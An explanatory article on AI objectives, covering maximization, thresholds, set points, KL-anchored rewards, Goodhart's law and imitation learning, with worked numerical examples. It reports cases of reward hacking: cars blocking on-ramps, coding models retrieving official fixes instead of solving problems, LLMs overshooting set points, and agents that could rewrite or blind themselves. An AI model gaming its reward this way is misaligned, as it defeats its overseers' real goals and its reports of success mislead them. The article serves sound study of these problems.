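# Matching a Reference versus Maximizing a Score in AI Objectives

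## Four ways to state a goal

An objective is the rule that ranks an AI system's behaviours from worse to better. Under many objectives, the best behaviour is the one that maximizes a score, such as points in a game or ratings from human judges. Under others, it is the one that most closely matches a reference, such as a set temperature, the behaviour of a typical person or an earlier version of the system itself. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often combine the two by training a model to raise a score while penalizing it for differing from the model it started as. The choice matters because the score almost never captures exactly what its designers want, and the harder a system works to raise a flawed score, the more damage the flaw can do.

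What an objective ranks is a policy, meaning the rule by which a system picks its actions or its words. A policy is usually a probability distribution. Written $\pi$, it gives each available action $a$ a probability $\pi(a)$. If each action also has a reward $r(a)$, the policy's average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a).$$

For a system that acts over many steps, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard extension, which adds up the rewards along the way, counts later ones somewhat less, and averages the total over everything that might happen. Most of the differences between forms of goal can be shown with a single choice.

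### The four forms

The most familiar goal in the field is an extremum:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r].$$

A salesperson on pure commission has a goal like this, because every additional sale earns more money. Minimizing a quantity is equivalent to maximizing its negative. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, treats most optimization as some variant of choosing the option with the highest score from a space of options. The formula doesn't define any score as good enough, so a policy worth 1,000.01 is chosen over one worth 1,000, even if it is much stranger, unless the score accounts for strangeness.

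A goal can also be to reach a threshold, like the pass mark on an exam. The requirement is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \ge c$ for some fixed $c$, and if only passing counts, 95 points are no better for the candidate than 60. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) applies the idea to repeated choices among uncertain options. It lists among the advantages that a satisficer can take less risk than a maximizer, and that the goal stays well defined even when several measures of performance trade off in complicated ways.

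In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design agents around sets of acceptable outcomes. One of their examples is a shopper who wants ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mix, for at most one euro apiece. With $o$ oranges, $a$ apples and a total cost of $k$, the acceptable set is $\{(o,a,k) : o,a \ge 0;\ k \le o+a = 10\}$. Six oranges and four apples for nine euros would meet the goal, and so would ten apples for ten euros. Neither counts as better under the goal, so the designer can choose between them on other grounds, such as caution.

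A thermostat has a matching goal:

$$\min_\pi\ D(\pi, \text{reference}),$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance that equals zero when the two agree. A room that is too warm counts as a failure just as a cold one does. The reference can be a number, a state of the world or a whole distribution of behaviour. Dima and colleagues mention designs at both ends of that range: decision transformers, which aim for one particular total reward, and active inference agents, which aim to produce one particular distribution of observations. Matching a distribution pins down far more than matching a number does, since very different policies can share an average.

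Matching a reference is also a form of optimization, since it minimizes a distance, but that distance can't go below zero. When the system can reproduce the reference, ordinary behaviour brings the distance to zero and there is nothing left to gain. The pressure to optimize returns when the system can't quite reach zero. The *soft optimizer* entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes a machine that must paint one car pink while changing as little else as it can. Such a machine might search through bizarre plans for one that reduces its impact in the twentieth decimal place.

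The common compromise is an anchored maximum. The system gains from a higher score and pays for its distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A goal can also combine a score to maximize with a penalty for departing from a reference, roughly as an editor tries to improve a manuscript while changing little of the author's wording. At penalty strength $\beta = 0$, the goal is simply to maximize the score, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches matching the reference. Developers use this form in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a learned estimate of human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the errors in it. Quantilizers, which choose at random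 from the best-scoring part of a reference distribution, are meant to achieve a similar compromise without a penalty.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

All of these goals except purely matching someone's behaviour need a score. In practice, designers use a score they can write down or measure, called the proxy reward. The true reward is what they care about, which they usually can't measure in full. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designers would have to weigh arrival time, comfort, traffic law and many other factors in a single formula.

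Designers pick a proxy because it tracks the true reward across the behaviour they have in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When all the cars drive as people normally do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the autonomous cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, while everyone on the ramps sat still. The loss in true reward was about 25 times as large as under human-like driving.

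Coding models show the same gap. Developers reward them for passing a project's tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that on hard problems, frontier models often obtain an existing answer instead of working one out, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix.

The general pattern is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

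*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that share the name. The mildest is noise. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will probably do better than chance but worse than the general trend suggests. Other variants involve interventions that break the link between proxy and goal, or people who game the measure. For a maximizer, the most worrying variant may be extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy tracks the goal for ordinary behaviour but fails at the extremes. A world in which the proxy takes an extreme value may be very different from the worlds in which anyone checked it.

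Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. The model behind the proxy may be too simple. For example, a straight line can fit the observed range well but be badly wrong beyond it, where terms that were too small to notice dominate. Or the relationship may change. A wind gauge that is accurate in a breeze can read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits, so the link between measured speed and damage no longer holds.

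Demski and Garrabrant warn that a proxy can show no sign of trouble under weak optimization and then break down sharply once the optimization is strong enough. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), this breakdown happens in language models when training pushes a model toward kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

Still, Goodhart's law is an adage and not a theorem. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, the true goal plus an error, and ask how the average of $G$ among options with $M > m$ changes as $m$ rises. If the goal and error follow bell curves (technically, are jointly Gaussian) and the goal varies more than the error, the average true value keeps rising. When the error is also independent of the goal and has half its variance, the average grows like two-thirds of $m$. The correlation between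 proxy and goal fades to zero among the top scorers, but this does no harm, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call the case benign. They also construct a case in which huge errors are far more common than huge true values and tend to occur with low true values. There, raising $m$ drives the average true value down to zero, the lowest possible value. Whether maximizing hurts therefore depends on the errors far out in the tail, where designers have the least data.

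Skalse and colleagues show how hard it is to choose a proxy that never misleads. An owner might value a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but reward the cleaning robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms, though the owner would prefer the reverse. If the robot may use any randomized policy, a proxy avoids all such reversals only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. This standard is strict because a single reversal violates it, even one that no training run would ever reach.

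### Measuring the distance between policies

An anchored goal needs a measure of how far one policy has moved from another. The building block is the density ratio, $\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$: how many times more likely an action is under the new policy than under the reference. The KL divergence (named after Kullback and Leibler), which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines as a safeguard in RLHF, averages the logarithm of that ratio:

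$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues prefer, averages the ratio itself and then subtracts one, so that identical policies sit at distance zero:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - 1.$$

If a reference does A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and a new policy does each half the time, the density ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for A and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for B. The KL divergence is 0.5 × ln 0.56 + 0.5 × ln 5, or about 0.51 nats. The chi-squared divergence is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 5 − 1, or about 1.78.

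If the reference instead does B only 0.1% of the time and the new policy stays at an even split, the ratio for B jumps from 5 to 500. KL rises to about 2.76, a bit more than five times its earlier value, while chi-squared rises to about 249, or 140 times its earlier value. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the KL penalty rises linearly with the logarithm of the ratio, while the chi-squared penalty rises exponentially with it.

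The order of the two policies in KL also matters. KL as defined above averages under the new policy. Swapping the policies in the formula, so that it averages under the reference, gives about 0.37 nats in the 90/10 case instead of 0.51. If the new policy ever takes an action that the reference never takes, both divergences in the formulas above become infinite.

### A proxy with a rare flaw

Suppose a system has three possible actions: acting in an ordinary way, acting well, and exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

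| Action | Probability under the reference | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Well | 9.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 10 | −50 |

A system that copies the reference earns a proxy reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.099 × 2 + 0.001 × 10 = 1.108. Its true reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.099 × 2 − 0.001 × 50 = 1.048. Copying keeps the exploit as rare as it was in the reference, but the flaw remains and lowers the true reward by 0.05 on average.

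A system that maximizes the proxy exploits the flaw every time, earning a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −50. The density ratio for the exploit is 1,000, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, and its chi-squared divergence is 999. Always acting well would earn the highest true reward, 2, but exploiting the flaw earns a higher proxy reward.

The flaw would be easy to miss. The two rewards agree perfectly on 99.9% of the reference's behaviour, and someone who checked a hundred of its actions would have about a 90% chance of seeing no exploit. But the one bad action lowers the true reward so much that, over the full distribution, the correlation between proxy and true reward is about −0.54. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the proxy wouldn't count as reasonable. However, their definition uses exact averages, and a designer normally has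 only a sample.

### Subtracting a baseline

Stating a goal relative to a reference doesn't by itself make the goal modest. "Beat the reference by as much as possible" means

$$\max_\pi\ \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\big),$$

and the term after the minus sign is a fixed number, 1.108 for the proxy in the example. The three actions now score −0.108, 0.892 and 8.892 instead of 1, 2 and 10. The exploit still wins, and by the same margin. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states the general principle for step-by-step decision problems: if two ways of totalling reward differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy, they have the same optimal policies.

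Other relative goals do differ from maximizing a score. "Beat the reference by at least 0.5" is a threshold, and "do what the reference does" is a match. Both compare the system with the reference, as "beat it by as much as possible" does, but a system that has met either goal gains nothing by increasing its lead to 8.892.

A baseline doesn't make an anchored goal more cautious either. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty stays the same when the reward shifts by an amount that depends only on the starting state (for a chatbot, the user's prompt). Unlike the distance penalty, a baseline doesn't change with the policy, so it can't hold the policy back.

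*Simplifying Model-based RL* (2022) states that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the problem has no terminal states. The condition matters because, when a task can end early, the amount added to the total depends on how many steps the agent takes. If each step gives a reward of 1 and an agent can finish in either five steps or ten, taking ten is better, with a total of 10 rather than 5. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes the totals to −10 for ten steps and −5 for five, so the agent now does best to finish quickly. This baseline favours finishing sooner regardless of what the reference would have done.

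## Fixed targets, thresholds and capped rewards

Herbert Simon proposed satisficing as a description of how people decide when they know only some of their options, calculate imperfectly and run out of time. He called their threshold for a good enough option an aspiration level. Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, quote Simon's 1955 remark that a player "needs only to look for a 'good' move" and not the best one. Satisficing is appealing for AI because a system with a modest goal might stop well short of the extremes where proxies fail. Critics reply that modest goals can still produce extreme behaviour, and that the outcome depends largely on exactly how the designer specifies the goal.

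### Aspiration levels

An aspiration level does more than end a search early. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, point to studies of foraging in which animals short of food tended to gamble on variable sources, while animals with enough preferred reliable ones. Their own model of repeated choice produces a similar switch. It gives option $i$ the value

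$$I_i = \rho_i\,(\bar r_i - S),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of past trials spent on that option, $\bar r_i$ is its average payoff so far and $S$ is the aspiration level. The agent always picks the option with the highest value.

Suppose one option gives a reward 60% of the time and another 50%, and the agent has spent 80% of its trials on the better one. With $S$ at 55%, the better option has a value of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the other 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01, so the agent keeps choosing the better one. With $S$ at 90%, both options fall short of $S$ and their values become −0.24 and −0.08, so the agent switches to the worse option because it has tried it less. It then switches back and forth indefinitely, spending about 43% of its trials on the worse option.

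Shinriki and colleagues saw the same restlessness in simulations with an unattainable target, and found that adjusting the target based on the evidence reduced the losses. A target can also be attainable but so high that satisficing amounts to maximizing. This happens when $S$ lies between the best and second-best payoffs, because only the best option qualifies.

### Exact numbers and set points

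A threshold sets a minimum but no maximum, so it doesn't suit quantities that can also be too high. *Aspiration-based designs 2* (Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives global mean temperature and a client's body mass as examples, and designs agents that try to make such a quantity equal a chosen number on average. In one example, a household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep about 5 in reserve. With $x$ apples left, its robot should aim to buy 21 + (5 − x), or 23 if three remain. Buying slightly too many one week and slightly too few the next does no harm, because the errors even out in the stock.

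Other errors do harm even when they average out to zero. An agent could return the expected global temperature to its pre-industrial value by randomizing, with the right probabilities, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. A set-point goal avoids this by penalizing each outcome for its distance above or below the target. Living things regulate themselves in this way, which biologists call homeostasis. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) point out in *BioBlue* that with a homeostatic goal, excess damages the thing the agent is pursuing. For example, a person who is too cold needs to warm up, but a body temperature of 45°C would harm them.

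### Why a modest target can lead to extreme measures

In the best-known objection, from *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the AI keeps looking for ways to make sure it has succeeded, because a sensible reasoner is never completely certain of anything.

The argument is easiest to see with a threshold. Li and colleagues represent a threshold as a utility of 1 for any result above it and 0 for any result below. The average of that utility is just the probability of success:

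$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)] = P(X > x_0).$$

An agent that maximizes expected utility maximizes the probability that it has hit its target, even when the target is modest. Suppose it has made the required paperclips and is 99% sure of the count, and each recount halves the chance of a mistake. After ten recounts it is about 99.999% sure, and an eleventh would still raise its expected utility. When counting no longer helps, better cameras, more computers to check the footage, or guards around the pile might. The same holds if the target is an exact number or a set point, since the agent can always be a little surer that it has hit the target.

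The argument assumes that checking carries no penalty for the agent. If each recount reduces utility by 0.001 units, the agent in this example stops after three, because the benefit of a fourth is only 0.000625. But then the designer has to set a suitable penalty for every extreme measure the agent might think of, which is much the same problem as writing a complete score.

One could instead let the agent stop once its expected result is good enough. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes a satisficer that values each paperclip equally and has a target of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten, and feels no need to count again. Armstrong's objection is that this agent has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. In general,

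$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{some agent maximizes } U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{some agent satisfices } U],$$

unless others punish the agent for being a maximizer. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to succeed.

The title overstates the inequality, which shows only that becoming a maximizer is an acceptable plan whenever the target is attainable. A satisficer has no reason to prefer it to other acceptable plans. BruceyB, a reader of the post, gave a contrived example in which a satisficer does have a reason. A game-show contestant with a target of 9 paperclips gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns the 9 down. As a satisficer she can't turn down 9, so her expected total is 8.5. As a maximizer she would expect 9, so she can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer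 before the game. Another reader replied that an agent that chooses its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the first offer. It would act like a maximizer in that game, but could still choose as a satisficer wherever several strategies are good enough.

Armstrong also reports trying and failing to design an agent that remains a satisficer. One fix suggested in the discussion of the post is to require that expected utility never drop below the threshold again. The agent could meet that requirement by blinding itself, because it would then receive no evidence that could lower its expected utility.

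Part of the disagreement comes from using the same name for two different goals. One goal is for the average number of paperclips to reach a threshold of, say, 9. An agent with this goal would accept a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips, because the average is 10, and this is the problem Armstrong raises. The other goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, counting at most 9 in any outcome. An agent with this goal would reject the gamble and make 9. But it would also keep recounting them, which is the problem Bostrom raises, because its expected score reaches 9 only if it is certain that it made them.

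### Choosing among acceptable plans

Both objections assume something about how the agent chooses among plans. Dima and colleagues suggest that choosing at random can itself be a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Whether this works depends on the distribution the agent draws from. In the earlier example with a rare flaw, a proxy threshold of 2 allows two actions, good work and the exploit. An agent that picks either with equal probability earns an average true reward of −24. If it instead picks them in proportion to how often the reference does them, as a quantilizer would, it does good work 99% of the time and exploits the flaw 1% of the time, for an average true reward of 1.48, compared with 1.048 for copying the reference.

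Heitzig and colleagues go further and drop maximization from the goal. Their basic algorithm takes a target for the average total and passes it along from step to step. In their worked example, a robot can walk to a market, take public transport, which gets there in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it buys either three or six apples. The algorithm first calculates the range of averages that each action allows:

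| Action | Lowest average | Highest average | Action's own target, if the overall target is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each action gets its own target, as close to 2.5 as its range allows. The robot then picks one action whose target is at or below 2.5 and another whose target is at or above it, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average 2.5. If it picks staying at home and walking, it walks and buys three apples with probability 5/6, which gives an average of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples.

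If the robot picks staying at home and public transport as its two options, it always takes public transport, because the target for public transport is already 2.5. This is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so a robot that reaches the market aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It meets this target by buying six apples a quarter of the time and three otherwise. The overall average is 2/3 × 3.75, which is again 2.5.

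Heitzig and colleagues prove that the average always equals the target if the target is feasible and the robot's model of the world is correct. A cruder agent could average 2.5 apples by getting as many as possible with probability 5/12 and none otherwise. The algorithm is meant to avoid such extremes, but it doesn't always do so. When an action's range doesn't include the target, the robot ends up at one end of the range and behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. This happens in the example when the robot walks and then buys as few apples as it can. Heitzig and colleagues suggest computing the ranges from two moderate policies instead of the most extreme ones.

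An exact target also partly answers Armstrong. Building a maximizer would overshoot the target, though the agent could still use one as half of a lottery that meets the target on average. The agent also has no reason to keep checking its results, because its goal concerns the average its model predicts, not how confident it is that it succeeded.

The main benefit of a target is that it leaves more freedom to choose a policy on other grounds. The SatisfIA project's *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* explains geometrically that very few policies maximize a score, while a great many meet a target. In the three-action example, all possible policies form a triangle. The policy that maximizes the proxy is one corner, those with an average proxy of exactly 1.5 form a line across the triangle, and those with an average between 1.4 and 1.6 form a strip.

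Even so, policies on the line for 1.5 range from an even mix of ordinary and good work, with a true reward of 1.5, to one that exploits the flaw one time in eighteen, with a true reward of about −1.8. Both meet the target, so it can't be used alone to choose between them. Dima and colleagues would add further criteria, such as closeness to a default policy learned from people, or avoiding situations where a malfunction could cause great disorder. They advise against maximizing these criteria too, and instead use them to weight a random choice.

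The project assumes that designers hard-code the decision algorithm and keep it separate from the model of the world. Most language models don't fit this assumption because each is a single large neural network that learns its own way of choosing, so the guarantees don't apply to them.

### Language models on set-point tasks

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models can hold a set point when asked to. They ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each on every task, with 100 steps per run. At each step the model saw the rules, the full history and its latest rewards, and replied with a whole number, or two if the task had two goals.

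In the simplest task, the model kept an internal level near a target by deciding how much to consume:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + a_t + \Delta_t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the amount consumed and $\Delta_t$ is a random change between −5 and 3. The model earned one point for each unit consumed, but if the level was more than 10 away from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of distance. Both models largely succeeded.

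A second task had two such levels, independent of each other, and both models sometimes drove one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept consuming for the second level, which was 227 units too high at step 100. In another run, it raised its consumption by five units at a time, with only brief interruptions, and finished 10,978 units above the target. Near the end of that run, it consumed 325 units in one step. This earned 325 points, but the penalty for exceeding the target was 109,840.

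In a third task, the models divided ten units per step between two stockpiles, with each added unit worth less as a stockpile grew. In one run without a hint to balance them, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units roughly evenly at first, but put everything into the first stockpile from step 11. It finished with 1,076 units in the first and 154 in the second, where an added unit would have been worth about seven times as much. A hint that balancing was beneficial improved performance but didn't prevent every failure. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that a model usually doesn't recover once it switches to this behaviour.

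The failure rate is harder to judge because Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the published excerpts to illustrate failures and report no aggregate scores. Some runs had no failures. The tasks also weren't pure set points, since consumption earned points and the prompt instructed the models to optimize for the best rewards.

It is also unclear whether the models were maximizing anything, since a competent maximizer of those rewards would have stopped at once. Amounts that climb 15, 20, 25, 30 look at least as much like a model continuing its own pattern, which is one explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer. Another is that training may add up separate rewards in a way that makes neglecting one of them acceptable. Either way, a model that can state a bounded goal may not stick to it over a long task.

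### Putting a cap on the reward

Developers can also build the limit into the reward used in training. The simplest version is a hard cap,

$$\tilde r(a) = \min\big(r(a),\, c\big).$$

In the three-action example, capping the score at 2 lowers the exploit's score from 10 to 2 and leaves ordinary work at 1 and good work at 2. A pure maximizer is then indifferent between good work, which has a true reward of 2, and the exploit, which has a true reward of −50.

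A KL penalty can break the tie, because it favours whatever the reference does more often. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 1$, this policy does ordinary work 76.8% of the time, good work 23.0% and the exploit 0.23%. Its true reward is about 1.11, slightly higher than that of copying the reference. Without the cap, the best policy under the same penalty would exploit the flaw 87% of the time and have a true reward of about −43.5.

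The cap also raises the correlation between proxy and true reward across the reference's behaviour, from about −0.54 to about +0.09, so the capped proxy would count as reasonable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

The gain is small, and it depends on how harmful the exploit is and where the cap is set. The exploit is still 2.3 times as common as in the reference, and if its harm were more than about 98 instead of 50, copying the reference would be better. A cap of 1 makes all three actions score the same, so the policy copies the reference. A cap of 3 makes the exploit score higher than good work again, and at $\beta = 1$ the true reward falls to about 0.91. A cap of 2 works here because it equals the score of the best honest action, which a designer would rarely know. It would also give no extra reward for real improvements scoring above 2.

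### Measuring rewards against a reference answer

A single cap for all prompts makes little sense for language models. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a score of 3 can be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Several methods therefore compare each answer's score with that of a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ to the same prompt. They apply the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, to the difference in scores to estimate the probability that a judge would prefer the new answer.

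*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) takes the logarithm of that probability:

$$u(y) = \ln \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

This reward approaches zero from below and never exceeds it. It rises at a rate of about 0.98 per point of raw score when an answer is four points worse than the reference, 0.5 when the two are level, and about 0.02 when the answer is four points better. Training therefore concentrates on poor answers, since raising the scores of good ones adds little reward. The reference's score is subtracted inside the curve, so it determines where the curve flattens, whereas subtracting a baseline from a plain reward changes nothing.

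The logarithm also helps when there are several goals. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being preferred for helpfulness and a 10% chance for harmlessness, while another has a 50% chance for each. Their raw scores have the same total. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.09 for the lopsided answer and 0.25 for the balanced one. When Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained models to be both helpful and harmless, the transformed rewards gave substantially better results than the raw ones.

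*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability itself, averaged over $M$ reference answers, and calls the method Preference As Reward:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big).$$

Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward for reinforcement learning should be bounded, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on two sets of human preference data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of another model, their method's win rate was at least 5 percentage points higher than competing methods' rates. The method needed only one reference answer and resisted reward hacking through two passes over the data. Unlike the logarithmic version, the sigmoid their method uses is also nearly flat for very bad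 answers, so training does little to improve them.

### Bounded but still maximized

These curves flatten but never stop rising, so none of them is a true cap, and the highest-scoring answer is still the best one. The same is true of a win rate, the probability that an answer scores higher than one drawn from the reference, with ties counted as half. A win rate can't exceed 100%, but maximizing it is still an extremal goal.

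The table applies each reward to the three-action example. The two sigmoid versions use an ordinary answer with a proxy score of 1 as the reference answer. The last column gives the true reward as the KL penalty shrinks towards zero.

| Reward used in training | Ordinary | Good work | Exploit | True reward as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw proxy | 1 | 2 | 10 | −50 |
| Proxy capped at 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.48 |
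| Log-sigmoid | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.0001 | −50 |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.9999 | −50 |
| Win rate | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.9995 | −50 |

With the hard cap and almost no penalty, the system draws from its top-scoring actions in proportion to the reference, so it reaches the same 1.48 as the random choice described earlier. With every other reward, the system eventually uses the exploit.

The curves still help a lot at moderate penalties. They shrink the exploit's lead over good work from 8 points to 0.31 for the log-sigmoid, 0.27 for the sigmoid and 0.05 for the win rate. With $\beta = 1$, all three give a true reward between 1.04 and 1.07, close to the reward from copying. Bounded rewards also keep rare, enormous errors in the proxy (heavy-tailed errors) from dominating the average. But they work by making the exploit barely worth the penalty, so they protect less when the penalty is small. With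 the win rate and $\beta = 0.01$, the policy exploits the flaw about 60% of the time.

### Thresholds on average rewards

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) puts the limit on the average reward instead of on each answer. The method is meant for systems with several reward models, each of which is a useful guide only up to some point. In one form, training keeps the policy close to where it started while holding each average at a threshold $\theta_i$:

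$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] = \theta_i \ \text{ for each } i.$$

Training raises the weight on each reward while that reward's average is too low and lowers it when the average is too high. The weight can turn negative, which penalizes the system for overshooting. In experiments with a small dialogue model based on GPT-2, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the point where a reward stops being useful depends on how the rewards correlate with each other. Keeping each reward within its useful range improved the model's results on their separate evaluation.

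A target for the average can still allow rare extremes, though. In the three-action example, among policies whose proxy averages exactly 2, the one closest to the reference exploits the flaw about 9.5% of the time and has a true reward of about −3.7. Under a KL penalty, capping each action's proxy at 2 never produced a true reward that low.

A lower threshold would help, but finding the right one requires information about the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues find their thresholds by checking where the separate evaluation peaks, and they also give a way to search for them within a single training run. In the example, proxy and true reward are negatively correlated from the start, so such a search would end at 1.108, the average proxy reward of copying the reference.

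## Imitating a reference, such as a typical human

Caps and thresholds limit how strongly a system maximizes a score, but the score itself can still be wrong. Imitation uses examples instead of a score. Designers collect examples of behaviour from a reference, usually a person or a group of people, and train a system to behave the same way. They use this approach for robots, self-driving cars, and the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict human text. Some researchers think copying people would keep even very capable AI systems safe. Others point out that a system that can't copy people perfectly will make some errors, and that the training objective may favour bad ones.

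### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats imitation as prediction: given a situation, the system predicts what the reference did next. In its most common form, it minimizes the KL divergence with the reference in first place:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi) = \min_\pi\ \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

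Training can change only $\pi$, so this amounts to minimizing the average of $-\ln \pi(a)$ over the actions in the demonstrations. This quantity is 0.69 for an action the model gave a 50% chance and 4.6 for one it gave a 1% chance. Designers need a record of what the reference did, but they don't need a reward.

In a task with many steps, however, the record covers only the situations the reference encountered. Suppose a car learns from a careful driver who never drifts towards the edge of the road. One small steering mistake puts the car in a position that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

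The standard worst-case argument shows how quickly such errors can add up. Let a task have $H$ steps worth at most one point each, and let the imitator have a small chance $\varepsilon$ of departing from the reference at each step. If it never gets back on track, a mistake at the first step costs $H$ points, a mistake at the second costs $H-1$, and so on. The expected loss is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon\,\big(H + (H-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

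With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, the loss is at most about 0.055 points in a 10-step task and about 5 points in a 100-step task, so a task ten times as long allows about 90 times the loss. If the imitator recovered at once and lost one point per mistake, the losses would be 0.01 and 0.1 points. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) credits the quadratic bound to Ross and Bagnell (2010).

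One remedy, used by an algorithm called DAgger, is to let the imitator act and ask the expert what to do in the situations the imitator reaches. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that DAgger's advantage depends on how much harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over afterwards. On a wide, empty road, the harm is small, and DAgger's loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. On a cliff edge, one mistake can lose all the remaining reward, and the loss again grows quadratically with the length of the task.

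Foster and colleagues also show that plain behaviour cloning can do better than the old bound suggests. They analyse whole demonstrations instead of multiplying up a per-step error rate. When the expert is deterministic and the imitator uses the same learned rule at every step, the loss grows at most linearly with the length of the task. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the imitator's loss as a share of the total reward didn't rise as the task got longer. But the proof assumes that the imitator can represent the expert exactly. For experts who act partly at random, as people do, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

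### Matching the situations a policy reaches

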